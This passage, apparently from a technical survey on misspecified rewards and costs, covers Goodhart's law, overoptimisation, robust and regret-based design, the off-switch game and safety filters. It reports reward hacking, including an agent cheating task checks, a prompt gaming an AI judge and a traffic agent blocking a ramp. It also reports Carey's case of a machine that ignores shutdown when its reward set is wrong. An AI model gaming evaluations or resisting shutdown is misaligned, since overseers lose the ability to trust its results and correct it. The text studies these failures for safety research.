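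Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. The process converges to the best state if, at each check, the person specifies only the most and the least sensitive attributes and the optimiser holds the rest constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each part is hard to implement. The optimiser must also not interfere with the person's ability to change the objective. The person doesn't have to write down the whole true utility, but they must know which attributes matter most at the moment.

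Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting information. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent maximising expected specified reward causes catastrophe unless the designer supplies an astronomical number of bits about the true reward. But under a condition on how much the available policies differ in quality, for any positive number of bits there is a specified reward with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the present state. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". In the example with two goods, an agent that could not raise x₁ above 1.2 would improve true utility from −0.29 to −0.04. The theorem shows that a suitable constraint exists, but the designer must still find it.

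### The turn at the boundary

The pattern of early gains and later losses is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how the pattern arises in Markov decision processes, even when the specified reward leaves nothing out.

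Their explanation uses the polytope of occupancy measures described earlier, where each reward function ranks policies by how far they lie along some direction. If the angle between the true and specified directions is less than 90°, moving along the specified direction also increases the true reward. But the optimiser eventually reaches a face of the polytope and can't go further that way. It then moves along the face in whichever direction still increases the specified reward, and the true reward may fall.

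For example, suppose a cleaning robot finds either a dirty room or a tidy room at each step, with equal probability whatever it did before. Let p be the probability that it cleans a dirty room and q the probability that it polishes the furniture in a tidy one. Each policy is then a point (p, q) in the unit square. Over one visit to each kind of room, the expected specified reward is 2p + q, but the expected true reward is 2p − q because polishing damages the furniture.

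| Stage | p | q | Specified reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the edge | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Optimum for the specified reward | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The specified direction is (2, 1), so p rises twice as fast as q. At first, the extra cleaning outweighs the damage. Once the robot cleans every dirty room, it can increase the specified reward only by polishing more, and the true reward falls.

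In this picture, the true reward falls after the turn only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the specified reward and the line perpendicular to the edge. Here the angles are 53° and 27°. A true reward of 2p + 0.5q would be only 13° from the specified one and would rise all the way.

In larger problems the optimiser reaches many faces, and each one can turn it in a direction that lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues show that under steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that increases the specified reward fastest, the gain in that reward per unit of distance never rises from one segment to the next. The angle between the path and the direction of the specified reward therefore grows as optimisation continues, making a fall in the true reward more likely. They expect most practical algorithms to follow roughly this path.

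To see how common such falls are, they ran experiments in small grid worlds, grids with a cliff, trees and randomly generated decision processes. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as true and mixed it with the other in different proportions to get a series of specified rewards. They varied the optimisation pressure by changing the weight on an entropy bonus or the precision of a Boltzmann-rational policy. In 19.3% of the 30,400 results, the true reward rose and then fell.

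That number includes every fall, however small, and it depends on how the rewards were generated. People don't choose reward functions at random, so a fifth is not an estimate of how often real projects have this problem. The result does show that the pattern can occur without unusual environments or carefully constructed errors. Karwowski and colleagues also found that it was less severe for agents that discount the future more heavily.

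### Stopping before the turn

The same geometry leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. A move at an angle φ to the specified reward gains cos φ times the reward's size per unit of distance. The true reward makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the move, so the move can lower the true reward only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The designer should therefore stop before the first move for which

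gain in specified reward / distance moved < sin θ × size of the specified reward.

Distance here means distance between occupancy measures, and the size is that of the part of the reward that affects the ranking of policies.

In the cleaning example, the specified reward has size √5 ≈ 2.24. With θ = 53°, the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79. The first move gains 2.24 per unit of distance, but the move along the edge would gain only 1, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops the robot at the edge, where the true reward is highest on the path.

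Karwowski and colleagues prove that no reward within θ of the specified one decreases before this point. If the gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path, as it does for steepest ascent, the stopping point also has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path. Some regret remains, since the robot's true reward at the edge is 1.25 and never polishing would earn 2. Their bound on this regret is loose, giving about 2.4 in this example when the actual regret is 0.75.

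The rule loses reward when the true reward would have kept rising. If polishing were worth twice as much as cleaning, the true reward would be p + 2q. That is 37° from the specified reward, so a designer who assumes θ = 53° can't rule it out. Stopping at the edge then gives a true reward of 2.5 instead of 3.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall. The average loss of true reward from stopping early was about 10% in the randomly generated processes and 44% in the grid with a cliff. The losses varied widely within each kind of environment. In half of the random processes the loss was at most about 0.1%, and in some runs stopping early increased the true reward. Smaller values of θ led to smaller losses.

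The guarantee holds only if θ, the assumed angle, is at least as large as the real one. Otherwise, the policy may be as bad as one from unrestricted optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the method that learned the reward or from expert judgements of the true reward. The designer also needs the occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large problems. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where it is essential to avoid a fall in the true reward.

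### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

Another line of work models optimisation as selection, leaving out how the optimiser moves. Each candidate has a true score G and a measured score M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error, and the designer keeps the fraction α with the highest M. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the result of selection depends on how likely very large errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak if M stops being informative among the top candidates but further selection does no harm, and strong if M and G become negatively correlated there.

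| True score G | Error ξ | Average G as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal, independent of G | keeps rising |
| uniform from 0 to 1 | exponential, independent of G | rises, then stays level |
| uniform from 0 to 1 | power law, independent of G | rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| never positive, with an exponential tail | power law with a heavier tail when G is worse | eventually falls without limit |

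The third row is the least intuitive, because the error is independent of a candidate's true score, G. When errors follow a power law, those above a high threshold exceed it on average by an amount proportional to the threshold. A candidate with a low G needs a larger error to pass the test, so if it passes, it tends to pass by more. The highest measured scores therefore belong disproportionately to candidates with a low G. With even stricter selection, the errors become so large that differences in G hardly matter, and the average returns to 0.5.

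For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective a designer should be. If the correlation between M and G over all candidates is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1) may do harm. This fraction is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit doesn't apply to normal errors, for which stricter selection keeps helping.

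The last row requires the error to depend on the true score, but this dependence can be hard to notice because the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of G. Only the probability of extreme errors differs, and very strict selection picks out the candidates most likely to have them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designer misjudges how strongly past content shapes a user's current preferences. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measured and true scores have a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best measured score has a true score of 986, while the best true score is 56,539. They describe the example as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about practice. In this simple model, the algorithm influences the responses it learns from, and they argue that such feedback may produce heavy-tailed errors.

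Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that G and ξ are independent and define the forms by what happens to G. In the benign form, M becomes uninformative among the top candidates but G still rises to its maximum. In the weak form, the average of G stays below G's maximum, and in the strong form it falls to G's minimum. The two papers therefore use "strong" differently. Uniform scores with power-law errors are strong under the 2024 definition but only weak under the 2025 one.

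They prove that normally distributed scores and errors give the benign form, even when correlated, if the score has the larger variance. They also construct a strong case in which the true score G is exponential with mean 1, the error follows a power law, and large errors tend to occur when G is small. Among candidates with M above m, the average of G is then about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b sets how fast the tail of the error distribution thins out.

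A thinner tail thus makes G fall faster as m rises, which Majka and El-Mhamdi present as a surprising effect of dependence. This is less surprising if the pressure is measured by the fraction selected. In their example that fraction is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so G averages about 0.01 among the top 1% for any b. G falls faster with a thinner tail because a smaller fraction passes each threshold, not because selecting the same fraction does more harm.

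*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this analysis to AI training, where the candidates are possible settings of a model's parameters. Which row of the table applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, which the designer can rarely determine from ordinary test data.

### Overoptimisation curves and phase transitions

Experiments from 2022 measured how the true score changes with optimisation pressure. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised language models against these. They measured the distance from the original model as d = √KL, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and fitted the change in the gold score by

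d(a − bd) for best-of-N selection, and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

with different constants a and b in each case. Both curves rise and then fall. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for instance, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. The divergence for best-of-N is about ln N − 1 for large N, so the peak comes at roughly N = 150, and all of the gain is gone only at about 24 million. The fall is less pronounced, as Karwowski and colleagues recount, when the learned reward model is larger or has more training data.

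A developer could anticipate the peak of a smooth curve like this by evaluating the true score occasionally. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found less gradual changes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote misspecified rewards for several simulated environments and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of the network. More capable agents often earned more specified reward but less true reward. Some cases showed a phase transition, in which a small increase in capability led to qualitatively different behaviour and a sharp fall in true reward. In a traffic simulation with average speed as the specified reward, smaller networks let cars merge from an on-ramp, but large enough networks learned to block the ramp, which kept traffic on the main road fast while the cars on the ramp waited.

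Such jumps resemble the sudden switches between policies in linear problems, and extrapolating from weaker agents can miss the failure altogether.

With methods such as best-of-N, the true score can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) attributes this finding to Khalaf and colleagues in 2025.

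Wahi compares three ways of optimising a language model system: changing the model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. The comparison is a calculation for five possible outputs, not an experiment on language models. A good output has a true reward of 0.9, and the original model's average true reward is 0.31. Of the two specified rewards, one overrates two poor outputs that the original model rarely gives, and the other overrates a worthless output that it gives half the time.

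| Method (stand-in used) | Rare poor outputs overrated | Common worthless output overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (free choice of probabilities with a KL penalty) | rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | falls as pressure increases |
| Selection (best-of-N) | rises to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 | falls as pressure increases |
| Prompt (one adjustable parameter within limits) | 0.60 at the limit | 0.04 at the limit |

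When the rare outputs are overrated, the true reward peaks when selecting from N = 8 samples and falls to 0.29 by N = 100, lower than with no selection. When the common output is overrated, even choosing the better of two samples cuts the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

The restricted prompt does fairly well when the errors are far from the original behaviour, because it can't fully reach them, but very badly when they are nearby. A limit on optimisation therefore helps only if it keeps the policy away from the outputs that the specified reward overrates. Wahi also points out that limiting edits to a prompt doesn't limit how much behaviour changes, since a single line can have a large effect. The stand-in for prompts is a simple mathematical family, so its numbers don't indicate how real prompts compare with training.

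The paper does cite one measurement from a production system, which Wahi reported earlier in 2026. Another language model judged whether the system's explanations matched a reference. An automatic revision of the prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. This is a single case, with no curve across levels of optimisation, but it fits a pattern described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), in which large models that exploit a reward rarely fail at the task completely and more often learn to look good in the evaluation.

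An independent check is therefore important. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing an optimised model with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts instead of relying on the reward model's score. In the production system, someone had to measure precision separately to discover that the higher pass rate was meaningless.

### Scores that count the wrong thing

The evaluator may have to decide what counts as success. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol differ widely depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. The specified score depends on whether the final result passes an automatic check, while the intended score depends on whether the model did the work.

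Suppose a model passes the check on 60% of eight-hour tasks, but a third of those passes come from exploiting the check. Counting every pass puts the time horizon above eight hours. Counting the exploits as failures lowers the success rate to 40% and puts the horizon below eight hours. If success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, the two estimates can be far apart. Discarding the runs with cheating can also bias the estimate, because nobody knows whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly.

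A wrong objective can also do serious harm without exploitation or extreme optimisation. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that helped a US hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' future medical spending, which depends on access to care as well as on illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients.

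The algorithm predicted costs well, in that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, above which the algorithm automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

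They also trained new predictors with the same data and learning method, changing only the target. Among the 3% of patients with the highest predicted values, 14.1% were Black when the target was total spending and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions, so the difference came from the choice of target. Working with the algorithm's maker, they then tried a target that combined health with spending, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. They could do this because the hospital's records contained a measure of illness that the original target had left out.

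## Policies designed for an uncertain objective

A designer without a measure like the hospital's record of illness may still know roughly what the true cost could be, as a set of possible cost functions or a probability distribution over them. The designer can then choose a policy that accounts for all of these possible costs instead of ĉ alone.

### The worst case over a set of costs

Worst-case design picks the policy whose highest cost over the set is lowest. Suppose the designer knows only that each ĉ(s, a) may be off by up to ε, independently of the others, which is also the assumption behind the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound. For any policy, the worst possibility is that every step costs ε more than specified. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies, so π̂ is still the best choice. All the extra caution has returned the policy that the designer already had. (As before, this can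 fail if the task may end. It can also fail if some actions have a larger ε than others.)

Worst-case design has more effect when the errors share a budget. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, limit the overall size of the error across all states and actions. With ν for the policy's occupancy measure and e = c − ĉ, as before, the error raises the average cost per step by Σ νe. If the squares of the errors add up to at most α², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this rise to α‖ν‖, where ‖ν‖ is the square root of Σ ν². Errors proportional to ν reach the limit, so worst-case design minimises

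specified cost per step + α‖ν‖.

The norm ‖ν‖ is largest for a policy that does the same thing all the time and falls as the policy spreads its time over more states and actions.

| Limit on the error | Penalty on the policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| each cost off by at most ε | ε, the same for every policy | none |
| squares add up to at most α² | α‖ν‖ | spreads time over states and actions |
| absolute errors add up to at most α | α × the largest entry of ν | reduces the most frequent choice |

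Suppose action A has a specified cost of 1 and action B of 1.2, and α = 0.5. If the policy always takes A, the whole error can fall on A and raise the cost to 1.5. The robust policy, which minimises the worst-case cost, takes A 65% of the time and limits the cost to 1.44. The worst errors for this policy make A and B cost 1.44 each. Gadot and colleagues prove that, for a convex set of cost functions, the robust policy is also optimal for one cost function in the set. But A and B are tied under that cost function in this example, so always taking A is optimal too, and an ordinary optimiser may not return the robust policy.

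Most earlier work assumed errors in different states are independent, because then a version of the Bellman equation still works. Gadot and colleagues show that applying this equation to a shared budget in effect gives every state the whole budget. If a policy visits 100 states equally often and always takes the same action in each, the correct penalty is α/10, but the state-by-state method gives a penalty of α. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a method for training directly against the worst-case reward, as an alternative to stopping early.

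### Why regularised policies tolerate some reward errors

Reinforcement learning researchers call a penalty on the policy regularisation, and many already use it for other reasons. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) prove in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that worst-case design over rewards, with a separate set for each state, is the same problem as ordinary optimisation with a penalty. If each set is a Euclidean ball, the penalty is on the norm of the action probabilities in each state, rather than on the occupancy measure.

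The equivalence saves much computation. On a 5 × 5 grid where both rewards and dynamics were uncertain, Derman and colleagues used a penalty to evaluate a policy in 0.02 seconds. A conventional robust method took 54.8 seconds to get the same values.

One can also start from a familiar penalty and ask which errors it covers. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, do this for the Kullback–Leibler penalty KL/β. Let μ(a) be the reference policy's probability of action a, and Δ(a) the amount by which the specified cost understates the true one. If in every state

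Σ μ(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1,

then the true cost of any policy is at most its specified cost plus KL/β. The designer who minimises the penalised objective is therefore minimising an upper bound on the true cost, valid for every error in this set.

Adding an entropy bonus also optimizes for the worst case over a set of rewards, but that set can exclude the original reward. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that reward plus entropy equals the lowest reward over a certain set. In its example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. With an entropy weight of 1, the best policy takes the first action 73% of the time, and its reward plus entropy is 2.31. This is also the lowest reward the policy earns over the set. No policy can earn more than 2 under the original rewards, so they can't be in the set. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that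 the method is not robust with respect to the reward it was trained on.

Brekelmans and colleagues remove this oddity by replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty on KL divergence from the uniform policy. The policy stays the same and the score falls by ln 2 to 1.62. The set now contains the original rewards, and its worst member lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so that each action is worth 1.62. A stronger penalty also enlarges the set, whereas with the entropy bonus it seemed as if the set might shrink.

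In this set, an understated cost for one action has to be balanced by overstated costs for others. That excludes the earlier example in which A's cost was right and B cost 100 instead of 0, however strong the penalty. The guarantee can be extended to such errors by adding

(1/β) ln Σ μ(a) exp(βΔ(a))

to the bound. If the reference policy takes B once in 10,000 steps, this term is 0.29 for β = 0.05 and 91 for β = 1. The designer still has to know how large the errors might be in order to choose the penalty.

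Eysenbach and Levine tested policies on four simulated control tasks with the worst rewards from their own set. Policies trained with an entropy bonus did well and ordinary ones did not. This supports the theorem, but it is weak evidence about the mistakes people make when they write rewards. An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves that for any set of rewards there is a single reward whose entropy-regularised policy is optimal in the worst case. That reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so finding it requires already knowing that policy, the same circularity as in Gros and Zanon's altered cost.

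### Worst cost or worst regret

Suppose A costs 1 and B costs somewhere between 0 and 1.8. The worst-case cost is 1 for A and 1.8 for B, so worst-case design picks A. But if B turns out to be free, choosing A wastes 1, while choosing B can never waste more than 0.8. A designer who minimises the largest possible regret therefore picks B. (If the policy may randomise, taking B 56% of the time limits the expected regret to 0.44.)

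Minimizing the maximum regret also helps here, where minimizing the worst-case cost did not. If A has a specified cost of 1 and B has a specified cost of 1.2, and each true cost may differ from its specified value by up to 0.5, always choosing A can lead to a regret of up to 0.8. Choosing B 40% of the time reduces this maximum to 0.48.

A standard objection to minimax regret is that its choice between two options can depend on which other options exist. In the earlier case, B costs 0 or 1.8. If we add an option C that costs 5 when B costs 0 and 0.2 when B costs 1.8, the largest regret is 1 for A, 1.6 for B and 5 for C. The designer then switches from B to A, even though C is not chosen. Minimizing worst-case cost avoids this problem, but it ignores how much the designer gives up by choosing cautiously.

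Minimax regret is most useful when the designer can ask questions. In the first example, learning whether B costs more than 1 is enough to remove all regret. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares two ways of choosing questions when each reward is known only to lie in an interval. The designer can ask either about the reward with the widest interval, to halve it, or about rewards that matter to the current solution. If a third option cost between 5 and 50, the first method would start with it, though no answer could affect the choice. In the paper's experiments, policies chosen by minimax regret had much lower true regret than policies chosen for the worst-case reward. This comparison favours the method designed to reduce regret, but regret is also what the designer cares about once the true reward is known.

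### The computational price

With known dynamics and a convex set of costs, minimising the worst-case cost is a convex problem, which standard software can solve. Minimising the worst-case regret is harder because regret compares the policy with the best alternative for each possible cost function. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) expresses a policy's regret as the expected sum of the amounts by which its actions are worse than the best ones. Each amount depends on the costs of acting optimally afterwards, including costs in other states, so one generally can't find the worst cost function one state at a time.

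For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the costs, so it is largest at a corner of the set of possible costs. If each of fifty costs can vary within its own interval, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) proves that finding the largest regret is NP-hard for general convex sets, even when the problem with known costs is easy. No efficient method is known for any NP-hard problem.

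A designer who knows the dynamics and has a short list of candidate costs can minimise the worst regret by computing the optimum for each candidate and then solving a linear programme. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) shows that the problem is hard, even for a finite list, when the candidates are whole decision processes that can differ in their dynamics. The proof turns a logical formula into such a list. The policy's actions assign true or false to each variable, and each process tests one clause of the formula, so a policy with zero regret exists only if some assignment satisfies every clause. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising the worst regret remains NP-hard when the uncertainty in each state and action is independent of the rest, although this independence makes minimising the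 worst-case cost tractable.

In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) consider only policies that are optimal for some possible reward. The full set of these policies is usually too large to use, but Regan and Boutilier report that a small subset gives very tight approximations to minimax regret. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they therefore use a subset, adding and removing policies as the user's answers narrow the possible rewards.

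### The specified cost as evidence

A designer who can attach probabilities to the possible costs can minimise the expected true cost. As in the predict-then-optimise problems, the total is linear in the unknown quantity, so the designer needs only the average cost function. If B's cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.8, its average is 0.9 and the designer picks B. Uncertainty alone therefore changes only which cost function the optimiser is given. It matters more if the designer is averse to risk, or if the controller can learn more before it acts.

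The probabilities have to come from somewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives them from the specified reward itself. The paper treats that reward as evidence about the true one, to be read in the light of the environment for which the designer wrote it. The designer presumably chose something that would work there. In terms of costs, the assumption is that the probability of writing ĉ when the true cost is c is proportional to

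exp(−β J(π̂; c)),

where J is the cost in the original environment and β measures how careful the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each c.

For example, suppose a designer sets a delivery robot's costs for a site with two routes, one with four steps of paving and the other with two steps of gravel. Paving costs 1 per step. The designer specifies 3 per step for gravel, so the robot takes the paving. Suppose also that gravel's true cost is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and that the designer could have specified either number. With β = 1, the designer specifies 3 with probability 88% if the true cost is 3, and 12% if it is 1. The robot should therefore assign 88% probability to gravel's true cost being 3.

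The site has no wet cement, and the specification gives cement a default cost of 0. At that site ĉ works equally well whatever cement really costs, so the 0 is not evidence of the real cost and the robot should keep its prior belief. Suppose the prior gives a 10% chance that a step on wet cement costs 50 and a 90% chance that it costs 0. At a new site, the robot can cross one step of cement or take four steps of paving. A robot that minimizes ĉ crosses the cement, even though the expected cost of crossing is 5 and the paving costs 4.

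Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample plausible rewards and choose the plan that does best under the worst of them. They tested this method on small grid maps. The designer's maps contained grass, paths and a target, and the later maps also contained lava. Robots that optimized the designer's reward as written crossed the lava much more often than robots that used the method. A second test imitated reward hacking, with sensors that agreed on the designer's maps but not on the new ones, and the method helped there too.

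These were toy problems, with rewards that were linear in a known list of features. The inference also takes a lot of computation, because the probability that the designer writes ĉ depends on how well every other cost function they might have written would have worked, and checking each one requires solving a planning problem. A robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will also avoid harmless shortcuts. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, count the assumption that the specified reward induces near-optimal behaviour among the more restrictive ones in this literature. They add that people may find it hard to supply a prior over rewards.

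### When uncertainty is a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that can learn more before acting by letting a person decide whether it should act. The machine can take an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

Suppose the machine assigns a 70% probability to the action reducing the person's true cost by 10 and a 30% probability to the action increasing it by 10. Acting at once reduces the expected cost by 4, and switching off leaves it unchanged. A person who knows the true cost will allow the action only when it helps, so waiting for the person's decision reduces the expected cost by 0.7 × 10 = 7. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, because the person's decision contains information that the machine lacks.

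The argument relies on several assumptions.

- The machine's only aim is to reduce the person's true cost.
- The person knows whether the action would help, and decides accordingly.
- Waiting costs nothing.
- The machine thinks it possible that the action is harmful.

The second assumption, that the person always decides correctly, can be relaxed. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting saves 7 − 10e, so it is better than acting when e is below 30%. When gains and losses are equal, as here, the machine should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine is. Once the machine is 99% confident, it will act without asking a person who errs 2% of the time. The machine therefore has less incentive to defer as it learns, which is what the person should want if the machine's confidence is justified.

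### When the true cost is outside the set

Ryan Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that this confidence may not be justified. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is a game in which a machine must infer the objective of the person it is helping. Carey constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible rewards removes the machine's reason to obey a shutdown command. In the example above, if the action saves 10 under every reward the machine considers possible, the command to switch off gives it no information about the action. The machine can explain the command only as the person's mistake, so by its own calculation it should carry on.

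Worst-case design has the same weakness. If B costs 5 when the designer thought it could cost at most 1.8, minimax regret still picks B, and the loss is 4 instead of the guaranteed maximum of 0.8. The set of possible cost functions is also a specification, and the guarantees hold only if that set contains the true one.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a machine that infers those preferences can do better than one that obeys every order, but it can do worse if its model of what people care about is wrong. A machine that considers too many features tends to obey more, while one that lacks a relevant feature tends to obey less. This suggests erring toward a broad set of possible objectives. Milli and colleagues also suggest that a machine could detect a missing feature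 by following orders at first and checking how often it would have disobeyed.

A broad set takes longer to learn from than a narrow one, and a risk-averse planner with a very broad set may refuse to do anything new. Carey proposes looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly, instead of relying on an entire prior. That would be safer against errors in the prior, but the machine would then obey even when it is right and the person is wrong.

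### Repairing the specified reward

The specified reward can also be corrected without a prior, as mistakes appear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the true reward as the specified reward plus an unknown correction, which a neural network learns over repeated rounds.

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record runs of this policy and of a reference policy, and ask a person which run in each pair is better.
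3. Adjust the correction to fit all the answers so far, and start again.

In the third step, the method keeps the correction small on pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. Where the original ranking was wrong, the method is biased toward lowering the reward of the worse run rather than raising that of the better one. This suits rewards that are too high for some unwanted behaviour, the typical error in reward hacking. The method relaxes both biases over time, in case the error is of another kind.

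The choice of runs matters as much as the fitting. In the earlier example, data from the reference policy rarely contained B, but the policy trained on ĉ takes B at every step, so the first comparison exposes the mistake. If B does real damage, these runs require a simulator.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world, using the true reward to simulate answers. In all four, it matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and optimising the specified reward with the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues. It usually needed fewer comparisons, and it also worked when the reference policy was poor or even random. However, the results are averages over three training runs per method, and the advantage in traffic control was not statistically significant.

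Their theory covers less than the experiments. One theorem bounds the regret of a variant that explores more deliberately, assuming that a run's return is linear in known features. For the version they tested, they prove instead that if the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee requires error-free comparisons of every pair of possible runs, based on how far each run falls short of optimal behaviour. A repaired reward also may not withstand stronger optimisation. In the insulin task, training on it for longer eventually made the results worse.

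### Constraints that hold whatever the cost

A designer who distrusts every available cost function can impose a condition that the controller must satisfy regardless of cost. Suppose a room must never fall below 19 °C, and its temperature follows x⁺ = x + u + w, where x is again measured from 20 °C and the disturbance w is at most 0.5 in magnitude. A safety filter checks each proposed input u. If x + u is at least −0.5, the filter leaves u unchanged; otherwise it raises u until x + u = −0.5. In both cases the next x is at least −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which is 19 °C, so a room that starts at or above 19 °C never falls below it.

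The cost function appears nowhere in this argument, so the guarantee holds for any ĉ and any optimiser. It does depend on the model, the limit on w, and the heater being able to supply an input of 0.5 when needed. Control engineers apply the same idea to more complicated systems by looking for a control barrier function, which is a function of the state that is nonnegative in safe states and that some input can always keep nonnegative. Constrained Markov decision processes, a common alternative in reinforcement learning, usually limit only the expected total of a second cost, so individual runs may still exceed the limit.

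The designer now has to specify the constraint correctly. In the example with two goods, a law guaranteeing 0.01 of the second good kept the loss finite, but someone had to know that the second good mattered. A quantity that nobody thought of will be missing from the constraint as well as the cost function.

A wrong cost also makes errors in the constraint more serious. If the specified cost counts only heating, the controller heats only when the filter intervenes to keep the room at or above 19 °C. If the occupants actually need 19.5 °C, they will often be too cold, whereas a thermostat with a reasonable cost would usually have kept the room well above both temperatures.

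Still, a limit is often easier to specify than a cost, because the designer has to say which temperatures are unacceptable but not how much energy a degree of comfort is worth.
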